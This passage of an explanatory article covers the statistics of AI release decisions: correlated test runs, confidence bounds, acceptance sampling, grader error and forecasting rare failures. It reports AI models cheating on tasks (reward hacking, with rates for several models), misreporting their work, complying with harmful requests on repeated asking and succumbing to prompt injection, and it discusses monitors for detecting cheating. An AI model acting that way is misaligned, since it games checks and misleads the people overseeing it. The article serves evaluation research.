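Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent tests they are worth. With 10 runs per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 3,000 results are worth about 545 independent tests. Running each prompt more often would barely help, because a prompt can never be worth more than 1/ρ tests. Here that limit is two, so the 300 prompts could not be worth more than 600 tests.

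Measured correlations can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, ran each prompt 20 times and collected 2,400 answers. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Repeated grading has the same problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models graded each item ten times, but the ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones because a grader mostly repeats the same mistakes.

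A model in which each prompt has its own failure rate, such as the beta-binomial distribution, gives a better upper bound than putting the effective sample size of 545 into the formula for a clean run. Kaur advises against using 545 this way because the exact method needs a whole number of independent tests and the design effect only describes how the variance grows. For 3,000 clean results from 300 prompts with ρ = 0.5, the beta-binomial bound is about 0.34%. In this example, using 545 is too pessimistic, with a bound of about 0.55%, while treating all 3,000 runs as independent gives 0.1%, which is too optimistic by a factor of more than three.

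The developer also can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because when every result is a pass there is no variance to divide between prompts and runs. The developer can use a value from an earlier evaluation in which some tests failed, though it may no longer apply. Otherwise, the safe course is to count each of the 300 prompts as one test, which gives a bound of 1%.

Readers of a published result need to know which unit the developer counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's document on its model Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

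### Studies that ran the same prompts many times

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much a model's behaviour varies on a single prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen 2026; first version 2025, revised October 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (starting numbers for the random choices) at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs.

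For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response had the same label as the majority of the 20 in 92.5% of cases. Among runs at the same temperature, the agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that a single run per prompt isn't enough for a reliable safety evaluation, and recommends at least three, or ten for decisions about deployment.

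That conclusion applies to classifying individual prompts, not to estimating a failure rate. Single runs misjudge some prompts in each direction, but the share of failures over many prompts is still an unbiased estimate of the rate, and testing new prompts improves it more than repeating old ones. Using only the most common label for each prompt can also hide failures. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full compliances, so its label was "partial" even though the model complied fully 40% of the time.

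An attacker can exploit varying behaviour by asking again. Larsen estimated that an attacker would need a median of two attempts to get full compliance, across the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced it at least once.

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, so the seed should make no difference. But Larsen found that between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts changed label across the five seeds. A likely cause is rounding in the graphics processors, which can vary with how the software groups requests. Even a tiny difference in rounding can change which token the model picks. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

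The grader caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 prompts, and for 9 of those prompts the grader labelled the responses inconsistently. For Llama, this happened on 1 of 643 such prompts. The grader ran at temperature 1, which probably made it less consistent.

Broadwater also found failures at temperature 0, then compared four models on roughly 225 prompts. With three runs per prompt, the average failure rate was 14.4%. Broadwater next ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. For most prompts, the measured rate settled only after 20 to 50 runs. Some models that had looked similar after three runs differed by up to a factor of two.

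Broadwater treats every run as an independent test and reports that failure rates rose as the number of runs increased. If the runs are independent, the expected share of failures is the same after 3 runs as after 100, but the number of prompts that have failed at least once grows. The 100 runs give a good estimate of the failure rate on each prompt but provide much less information about other prompts. If ρ were 0.5, each model's 22,500 results at temperature 0 would provide only as much information as about 446 independent tests.

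Consistency between runs is not a sign of quality either. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try three ways of recovering from a failed task and checked whether separate runs picked the same one as best. For one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the runs agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen method succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. Whenever the runs agreed, all three methods had tied with zero successes.

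### Error bars for small evaluations

Developers often report a measured rate with an error bar based on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred tests. In their simulations with 100 tests, error bars that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the share was lower for smaller samples. The problem is worst when the tests find no failures. The usual formula multiplies the measured rate by one minus that rate, so the error bar has zero width, as if the developer had proved that the model never fails.

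Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval is a different approximation that stays sensible for failure rates near zero. The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating all failure rates as equally likely at first, then updating on the results. They consider Clopper–Pearson too conservative because its intervals are wider than necessary.

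GS and colleagues choose Clopper–Pearson because its coverage never falls below the stated level. That is a reason to prefer it for a release gate, where an interval that is too narrow may let a bad model through, though one that is too wide may hold back an acceptable model. Under a one-sided 95% Wilson bound, 268 clean tests are enough to claim a failure rate below 1%, but a model with a rate of exactly 1% passes all 268 tests 6.8% of the time. The Bayesian bound is almost identical to the Clopper–Pearson bound because its starting assumption counts as just one extra clean test.

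None of these intervals allows for correlated tests. Repeated prompts can cause correlation, and so can problems that share a template or come from the same software project, which Qiu examined in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (November 2026). One benchmark consists of school mathematics problems, with many variants of each template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. With 10 variants of each of 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary error bar stayed the same width, so the share of draws in which it contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

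Qiu advises estimating ρ from a pilot or from earlier results, and multiplying the width of the error bar by the square root of the design effect. On the mathematics problems, this brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. An evaluation with only a few sources to compare can't provide a good estimate of its own ρ. On a programming benchmark, the published results of ten earlier systems were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one, and the results of three were nearly as good.

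Qiu tested this correction on scores well away from zero. It doesn't help when a run has no failures, because an error bar of zero width stays at zero however much the developer widens it. The correction also failed on a measure that gave the model 16 attempts at each problem and counted any success. Coverage there fell as low as 76%. This matters for safety tests that count a prompt as a failure if any of several attempts goes wrong, because they use the same kind of measure.

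For a result with few or no failures, Kaur recommends reporting the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, a second bound that allows for correlation, the number of runs per prompt, and the value of ρ. Developers would also have to publish the number of tests and the number of failures, counted in the same unit. In nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both numbers stated exactly. None of the nine documents included the information about correlation needed to interpret such numbers.

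## Where is the threshold set, and how often is the decision wrong?

Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a type of failure at 1%, and the model completes 100 tests without a failure. The upper confidence bound on its failure rate is then 2.95%. The true rate could be far below the threshold or nearly three times as high, and 100 tests are too few to determine which. The release decision therefore depends on the burden of proof.

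### The burden of proof

Under the rule "release unless shown unsafe", a developer holds a model back only if tests prove that its failure rate is above 1%. Under "hold unless shown safe", the developer releases it only if tests prove that the rate is below 1%. A model that passes all 100 tests has not been proved to be on either side of 1%, so the developer releases it under the first rule and holds it back under the second.

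"Release unless shown unsafe" is more lenient than it sounds. Suppose the threshold is a 1% failure rate and a developer runs 100 tests. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 7.9% chance of failing at least three, so three failures don't prove, at the usual 5% level, that a model's rate is above 1%. The developer could therefore release a model that failed three times as often as the threshold allows. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass 65% of the time. The rule also gives developers a reason to run very few tests, since so few would rarely prove that anything is wrong. Under "hold unless shown safe", a developer must run at least 299 tests before it can release the model.

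GS and colleagues apply the stricter rule to their controllers, certifying one only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the threshold. They separate the confidence level, which sets how much uncertainty from limited testing the developer will accept, from the threshold, which sets the failure rate it will accept. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% doesn't lower the failure rate that a lax threshold allows.

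*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that a model is unsafe until tests show otherwise, so certifying an unsafe model is a Type I error. Quality engineers in manufacturing usually assume that the goods are acceptable, so for them a Type I error is rejecting a good batch. The terms "false pass" and "false block" avoid this confusion. A false pass releases a model whose true rate is above the threshold, and a false block holds back a model whose true rate is below it.

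### How often one rule is wrong

The smallest evaluation that can rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence requires a model to pass 299 tests with no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% still has a 5% chance of passing. This is the highest chance of a false pass, because models with higher failure rates pass less often. False blocks are much more common. A model with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, passes only 22% of the time. Even a model at 0.1%, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least one test and being blocked.

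An operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the true failure rate. It comes from acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a random sample from a batch of goods and uses the result to accept or reject the whole batch. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US military first applied the method to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet uses it up, so the military could not test them all, but shipping untested bullets could have been disastrous in battle.

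A sampling plan consists of a sample size n and the largest number of failures c that the inspector will accept. The chance of passing at a true failure rate p is the sum of the chances of every acceptable result:

P(pass) = Σ (from d = 0 to c) [n! / (d!(n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* describes a plan that tests 52 items from each batch and accepts the batch if no more than 3 are defective. The plan accepts 93% of batches in which 3% of the items are defective, 50% of batches at 7%, and 11.5% at 12%. Because the chance of acceptance falls gradually as the defect rate rises, no single defect rate separates the batches the plan accepts from those it rejects.

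The same formula shows how to reduce false blocks without allowing more false passes. Under all three plans in the table, a model with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing.

| True failure rate | No failures in 299 tests | Up to 2 in 628 | Up to 22 in 3,140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% | over 99.9% |

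To get the plan in the last column, a developer picks two points on the curve, here a 95% chance of passing at a 0.5% failure rate and a 5% chance at 1%, and solves for n and c. With ten times as many tests as the plan that allows no failures, this plan almost always passes the 0.5% model, which the zero-failure plan usually blocks. Although it allows 22 failures, it is equally strict at 1% and stricter above that.

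The share of released models that are bad depends on the mix of candidates as well as on the curve. If 80 of 100 candidates have a rate of 0.1% and 20 have a rate just over 1%, about 59 of the good models and 1 of the bad ones pass the 299-test rule. About 21 of the 40 models the developer holds back are good, so just over half of the blocks are mistakes. With 80 bad candidates and 20 good ones, about 4 of the 19 released models would be over the threshold, although the rule and its 5% risk are the same.

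A factory can inspect every item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. In NIST's example, this keeps the average share of defects in outgoing goods at or below 3.7%, however bad the incoming batches are. AI developers can't do the same because a model has no finite set of answers to inspect. A developer who rejects a model has to change it and test again, or retest it unchanged.

### Retests and multiple criteria

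Retesting an unchanged model raises the risk of a false pass. If the developer draws 299 new tests each time and stops at the first clean run, the 1% model has a 23% chance of passing within five attempts. The 0.5% model's chance rises from 22% to 72%. A developer who believes the first result was bad luck may well be right, since false blocks are common under this rule.

The developer could make better use of the extra tests by planning the five runs of 299 as a single evaluation of 1,495 tests from the start. If up to 8 failures were allowed, the 0.5% model would pass about two-thirds of the time and the 1% model less than 4% of the time. The acceptable model would pass almost as often as with five separate runs, and the risk of a false pass would be about a sixth as large.

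Adding criteria has the opposite effect. A developer might require a model to pass separate tests for problems such as false reports, harmful advice and leaks of private data. Suppose there are 20 criteria, and a sound model has a 5% chance of a false block on each. If the results are independent, the model passes all 20 only 36% of the time, so the developer blocks it 64% of the time. If the same weakness in the tests caused all the false blocks, the developer might block it as little as 5% of the time. Under the 299-test rule, a model with a 0.1% failure rate on each of 20 independent criteria would pass them all only about once in 400 tries.

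A team that keeps blocking sound models will be tempted to waive a criterion. Under the strict rule, a model that is just over the threshold on one criterion and sound on the other 19 has about a 2% chance of passing. If the developer waives any one failed criterion for every candidate, that chance rises to 40%. Running larger evaluations is safer than waiving a criterion, because it reduces false blocks on each criterion without changing the limit on false passes.

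### What should the threshold measure?

All these examples use an absolute rate, such as 1% of replies. An absolute rate is simple to state and doesn't change when competing models do. But somebody has to justify the number, and few kinds of model failure have a rate that everyone agrees is acceptable.

A developer can avoid choosing a numerical threshold by requiring the candidate to be no worse than the model it replaces. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1.0% to 1.5%, at a one-sided 5% significance level, the developer needs about 6,100 tests per model. With 1,000 tests per model, the chance is only 26%, so a rule of "release unless shown worse" would usually let through a candidate that fails 50% more often than its predecessor. Five such releases in a row would raise the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.6%.

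If the burden of proof is reversed and the developer must show that the new model is better, an equally good model will almost never pass. The developer therefore has to choose a margin by which the new model may be worse. If both models really fail 1.0% of the time, about 4,900 tests per model give an 80% chance of showing that the new one is less than half a percentage point worse. The developer should measure the margin from a fixed baseline so that small losses can't accumulate from one release to the next.

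Neither kind of threshold accounts for how severe a failure is. Microsoft's bug bar rated severity but ignored frequency. A severity-weighted threshold combines the two by giving each failure points based on its severity. In this invented example, a minor failure counts 1 point and a serious one counts either 100 or 10.

| | Minor failures per 100,000 replies | Serious failures per 100,000 replies | Points if serious = 100 | Points if serious = 10 |
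|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| Model B | 500 | 40 | 4,500 | 900 |

A fails almost four times as often as B. B still scores better if a serious failure counts 10 points, but worse if it counts 100. The ranking changes at 50 points, and testing can't settle whether 50 is the right weight. Weighting also makes the total depend heavily on rare events. In 10,000 tests, the developer would expect one serious failure from A and four from B, but with numbers this small, A could easily have more than B by chance.

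A simpler option is to count only failures above some level of severity. OpenAI did this when it compared GPT-6 Astra with Sol and found roughly half as many higher-severity flags for Astra. Because the result is relative, it shows an improvement but not whether Astra's rate is acceptable.

Expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by the amount of use and the severity of each failure. At a million tasks a day, the hypothetical assistant that misreports its work makes 500 false reports. If its successor fails half as often but is cheap enough to attract three times the work, it makes 750. The successor would still count as an improvement under a threshold on the failure rate. The security company Gray Swan makes the same point in its report on the rates of cheating it measured. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company as saying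 that a rate that looks small "still adds up to frequent dishonest actions".

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that the consequences of cheating could get worse even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

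Expected harm is the closest of these measures to what a developer should care about, but it is the hardest to use in a release decision. Before release, the developer can only forecast how many people will use the model and for what. An acceptable level of harm can also require a failure rate too low to verify by testing. If a model has 100 million conversations a day and the developer would accept ten failures of some kind per day, the failure rate can be at most 1 in 10 million. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30 million tests without a failure.

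### When the grader makes mistakes

So far, every failure in a test has been a real one. In practice a grader misses some failures and flags some good responses, and both mistakes move the measured rate. Let t be the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. Then, as Feng and colleagues set out:

measured rate = f + (t − f) × true rate

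If a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good responses, a flawless model would have a measured failure rate of 2%. A developer who compared measured rates with a 1% threshold would therefore block every model. If the grader never raised a false alarm but caught only 60% of failures, a model with a true failure rate of 1.5% would have a measured rate of 0.9% and fall below the threshold.

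Feng and colleagues correct for this by putting the threshold through the same formula. With the 90% and 2% grader, a true rate of 1% corresponds to a measured rate of 2.88%, so that becomes the new threshold. The developer knows t and f only from a set of responses that people have also labelled, however, so the measured rate has to be below 2.88% by a margin:

margin = 1.645 × √[ m(1 − m)/N + a² × t(1 − t)/k₁ + (1 − a)² × f(1 − f)/k₀ ]

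Here a is the original threshold, m is the shifted threshold, and N is the number of responses that only the automated grader has labelled. People have labelled k₁ bad responses and k₀ good ones. The figure 1.645 gives 95% confidence. The three terms under the root account for random variation in the large test, uncertainty about how many failures the grader catches, and uncertainty about its false alarms.

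With 10,000 graded responses and 1,000 human labels, of which 10 are failures, the margin is 0.79 percentage points. To pass, a model's measured failure rate must be below 2.09%. A flawless model would average 2%, so a model needs a true rate of about 0.1% to have an even chance of passing. If the developer knew t and f exactly, a true rate of about 0.7% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate them the "Oracle Gap". More than four-fifths of the variance here comes from the estimate of false alarms, so the cheapest improvement is to have people label more good responses.

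An automated grader may not be worth using when failures are rare, because its false alarms can obscure the real failures it is meant to count. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which their method is more likely to pass a safe model than the human labels alone. With a failure threshold of 1%, a true failure rate of 0.5% and a grader that catches 90% of failures, the condition holds only if the grader wrongly flags fewer than about 0.2% of good responses.

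In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful chatbot answers, the method kept false passes at about the intended 5%. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually blocked fewer safe models. It uses the automated labels to make the estimate from human labels more precise, without modelling the grader's mistakes. Feng and colleagues prefer their own method because it lets the developer see what is wrong with the grader. One of their demonstrations used a threshold of 25%, far from the rates that matter at most release gates, and they warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare. They also warn against choosing the grader on the same human-labelled responses that later calibrate it, since the developer would tend to pick one that did well on those responses by chance.

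Public bodies that count cheating by AI models have put much of their effort into removing false alarms. UK AISI revised its automated monitor several times for this purpose, then used examples that people had found by hand to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed. It presents its cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported, and cautions that its figures show what its tool detected and aren't absolute claims about a model. Avoiding false alarms is sensible when publishing an accusation, but at a release gate, missed failures lead to false passes. If a grader has no false alarms but catches only 80% of failures, a 1% limit on the true failure rate becomes a 0.8% limit on the measured rate, before the developer subtracts any margin.

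### A gate that releases almost nothing

A gate can achieve a low rate of false passes by blocking nearly everything, as an example from finance shows. In *Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflows*, Dixon, Nortier and Noguer i Alonso (2026) tested gates that decide whether a single answer or action from an AI system may go ahead. These gates don't decide whether to launch a model, but both decisions can go wrong in the same ways. Of the 1,200 test cases, 540 were safe to release and 660 were not.

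The open model GPT-OSS-20B, deciding alone, released 452 of the 660 unsafe cases. A "flat" gate, which used the model's uncertainty about each part of the work, released only 1. That would make it the best choice if only unsafe releases counted, but it also released only 6 of the 540 safe cases.

The flat gate failed because it did not account for how the components were connected. Dixon and colleagues built the cases in pairs with the same event and components, and in most pairs the only relevant difference was whether the affected component could influence the final action. Their own gate, which traces those connections, released all 540 safe cases and 8 of the unsafe ones.

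The gate failed the criterion set in advance, which was zero unsafe releases. It allowed eight, a rate of 1.21% with an upper bound of 2.18%. In all eight cases the model was confidently wrong in finding no fault, and tracing the connections can't reveal a fault that the model never registered. None of the eight was among the 120 "red-line" cases, the failures that no other merit could offset, so the gate might have passed under a severity-weighted criterion.

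The zero criterion was stringent, but meeting it would not prove that a gate never releases unsafe cases. A gate that released 1 unsafe case in 1,000 would have about a 52% chance of a perfect score on 660 cases, and even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of 0.45% on the rate of unsafe releases. When Dixon and colleagues ran the same gate with another model, Qwen3-8B, it met the criterion and again released every safe case. The flat gate released 520 unsafe cases with Qwen3-8B, so its strictness with GPT-OSS-20B had resulted by chance from that model's uncertainty figures. Dixon also created the benchmark, so a trial on someone else's cases would be stronger evidence.

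A model can look safe by doing nothing useful, just as a release gate can look safe by blocking every release. GS and colleagues point out that a controller could avoid every safety violation by ending each run immediately, so they count a run as a failure if the controller breaks a safety limit or doesn't complete its task. The equivalent for a language model is to count needless refusals as failures, along with harmful answers.

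### Do developers share a threshold?

Cheating is a useful behaviour to compare because hardly anyone would defend it. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests for reward hacking, where an AI agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these reward hacking rates across 25 scenarios.

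| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All five models were available to users. Any common limit on this test would have had to be above 62.8% for all five to pass, and a limit that high would restrict very little. Gray Swan says the rate to aim for is "very close to 0%".

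The smaller differences are less certain because there are only 25 scenarios. If the intraclass correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, even unlimited runs would provide only as much information as 50 independent tests. That is too few to establish that Astra would cheat less than Fable in other situations, but more than enough to distinguish either from Grok. The scenarios also give the agent an opportunity to cheat, so the rates don't measure how often it would cheat in ordinary use.

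The ranking of the models changes with the hazard. Two of Google's other models resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3%. The rates also depend on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gave 13 earlier models tasks with tempting shortcuts, found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. A rule that models may cheat in no more than 5% of tasks would therefore mean little until developers agreed on the tasks.

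### The case for and against fixed numbers

A numerical threshold fixed in advance binds a developer more tightly than a promise of "acceptable" risk, because outsiders can compare it with the result, and a manager who wants to release the model anyway has to waive it openly. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute asks OpenAI to make its thresholds "measurable, risk-tiered, and externally enforceable", and to commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses one. Most developers' safety policies rely less on numbers. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, names xAI and Magic as exceptions whose policies rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

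Yet xAI also makes Grok 4.7, which cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs. A numerical policy limits only the behaviour measured by the tests it names. It also gives the developer a reason to improve the score in the easiest way, such as training on similar prompts, choosing a more lenient grader or retesting until the result is good. Gray Swan, quoted by TechRadar, attributes much of the cheating to training that rewards a model for satisfying a check even when it has skipped the work, and a company that has to meet a numerical limit has a similar incentive.

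Fixed thresholds can also look more exact than they are. A threshold of 1% implies that a model scoring 0.9% is safe and one scoring 1.1% is not, but a different grader or set of prompts could move the same model across it. When a harm is so rare or so hard to simulate that any threshold would be a guess, it is more honest to write a judgement instead.

When failures are common enough to count, most of these objections are reasons to specify more than the threshold. Before testing begins, a developer could publish the set of situations, the number of tests, the grader's error rates and the number of attempts allowed. It could also state two failure rates, one at which a model should nearly always pass and one at which it should nearly always fail. If those rates were 0.5% and 1%, the developer would commit to running 3,140 independent tests and passing the model only if it failed no more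 than 22. An outside auditor with the records could check whether the developer had kept to this.

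## What do average failure rates miss?

A failure rate is an average over the situations in the evaluation, and it counts only failures that the grader recognises. A developer can measure it correctly and still release a model with a failure too rare to appear in testing, or one that nobody thought to look for. The rate is also a poor guide to what happens when someone tries to make the model fail.

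### Failures too rare for testing

Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in 1 of every 10 million conversations, and its developer tests it on 1 million. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%, so the developer will probably miss it. If the service then handles 100 million conversations a day, the failure will occur about ten times on the first day.

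Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. The usual requirement for the most critical systems on a civil airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

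In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test whether a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. The table gives the expected wait for a single failure.

| Copies running at once | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
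| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Aircraft systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

Repairing flaws as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because each remaining flaw tends to be rarer than the last. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and waiting for the 23rd to appear would take about 340,000 years.

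Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean test should lead someone to expect. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer has no other reason to trust it, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the program has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. The same formula works with conversations in place of hours. After 1 million test conversations without a failure, the developer should give even odds that the next million will also have none. A service with 100 million conversations a day handles a million in under 15 minutes, and its chance of getting through the first day without a failure is about 1%.

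A developer may have other grounds for confidence, but the argument then rests mostly on those grounds rather than on the test. Littlewood and Strigini found that to claim a program will typically run a thousand times as long as its test before failing, an observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins. A good record with earlier products adds less confidence than one might hope. If the new product resembles the old ones, their formula gives a method that has succeeded n times out of n an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, which is 92% after ten successes.

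According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 similarly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but notes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

The argument is weaker for language models in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years is for testing a system in real time when it receives ten inputs a second. They accepted that testing takes far less time for a slow system that testers can run quickly. If the system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10 million for a language model takes about 30 million conversations without a failure, and running that many is mainly a matter of cost.

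In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that the limit was now how far anyone could trust the test set-up and whatever judged the answers. For an AI model, the grader judges the answers. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10 million and the grader wrongly flags 1 good conversation in 10,000, a run of 30 million conversations will produce about three real failures, which someone has to find among about 3,000 false alarms.

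They also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. When the evidence can't support a claim, they thought it more honest to openly set a less strict requirement, as a decision about acceptable risk, than to overstate the evidence.

### Testing more where the risk is

A developer is more likely to find a rare failure if it draws more of its tests from risky situations. It can then correct for that choice when estimating the overall failure rate. Suppose the failure that occurs in 1 of 10 million conversations happens only when people ask about medication, which they do in 1% of conversations. The failure rate in those conversations is then 1 in 100,000. If the developer takes half of the million tests from this group, it can expect five failures, and the chance of seeing at least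 one rises from 9.5% to 99.3%.

Each of those failures must count for less, because medication is 50 times as common in the tests as in ordinary use. To correct for this, multiply each failure by the situation's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. Here that is 1% divided by 50%, or 0.02. Five failures then count as 0.1, and 0.1 in a million is 1 in 10 million, the correct rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) includes this correction in its own method.

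The developer has to know both shares. If medication actually made up 2% of real use, the estimate would be half the true rate. Li and colleagues also require a ceiling on the correction, so the developer can't leave out any part of real use.

Weighted sampling is best for measuring a danger the developer already suspects, and it works badly if the developer is wrong about where the risk is. If the failure occurs only in conversations that aren't about medication, the half-million tests on those conversations have about a 5% chance of showing it, roughly half the chance with ordinary sampling.

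### Forecasting from near misses

A model's answers to the same query vary, so it can pass once and still have a real probability of failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for each query and used the highest values to forecast the model's behavior over many more queries.

They start with a few hundred queries and estimate p, the probability that the model fails on each one. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, far enough into the tail, these scores follow a straight line:

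log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives a forecast for queries worse than any in the test. In an invented example, the worst 1% of queries have a failure probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the worst 0.1% at least 1 in 1,000. A line through those two points puts the worst query in 10,000 at about 1 in 180 and the worst in 100,000 at about 1 in 50. The developer can therefore forecast a serious problem even if no single-shot test produced a failure.

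For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from small sets of these queries and checked them against results from larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query's failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

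Results across all the set sizes were weaker. Although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake at a release gate because it can lead to a false pass.

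Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful text, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale word. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 sets of operating instructions, and it again did better than the simpler method. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it does in open-ended work.

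The method lets developers use a query's failure probability as a rough measure of margin, which Littlewood and Strigini thought software lacked. An engineer can load a beam beyond its normal stress to learn how much margin it has, but ordinary software gives no such warning before it fails.

The forecast still relies on the strong assumptions that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. The line is fitted to ten points, so it can change a lot depending on which queries happened to be in the test, and the true tail may begin beyond those points. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but generating that many to check would be too expensive.

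### Failures nobody listed

All of these methods estimate the rate of a failure that somebody has already described. For failures of an unknown kind, there is an estimate that dates from wartime code-breaking. I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). It is usually explained with animals. A naturalist has caught n animals and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet seen. If f₁ species have turned up exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is:

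chance of something new ≈ f₁ / n

This is because any one of the n animals could have been caught last. That animal would have belonged to a new species only if no other animal in the sample shared its species, which is true for a fraction f₁/n of the animals.

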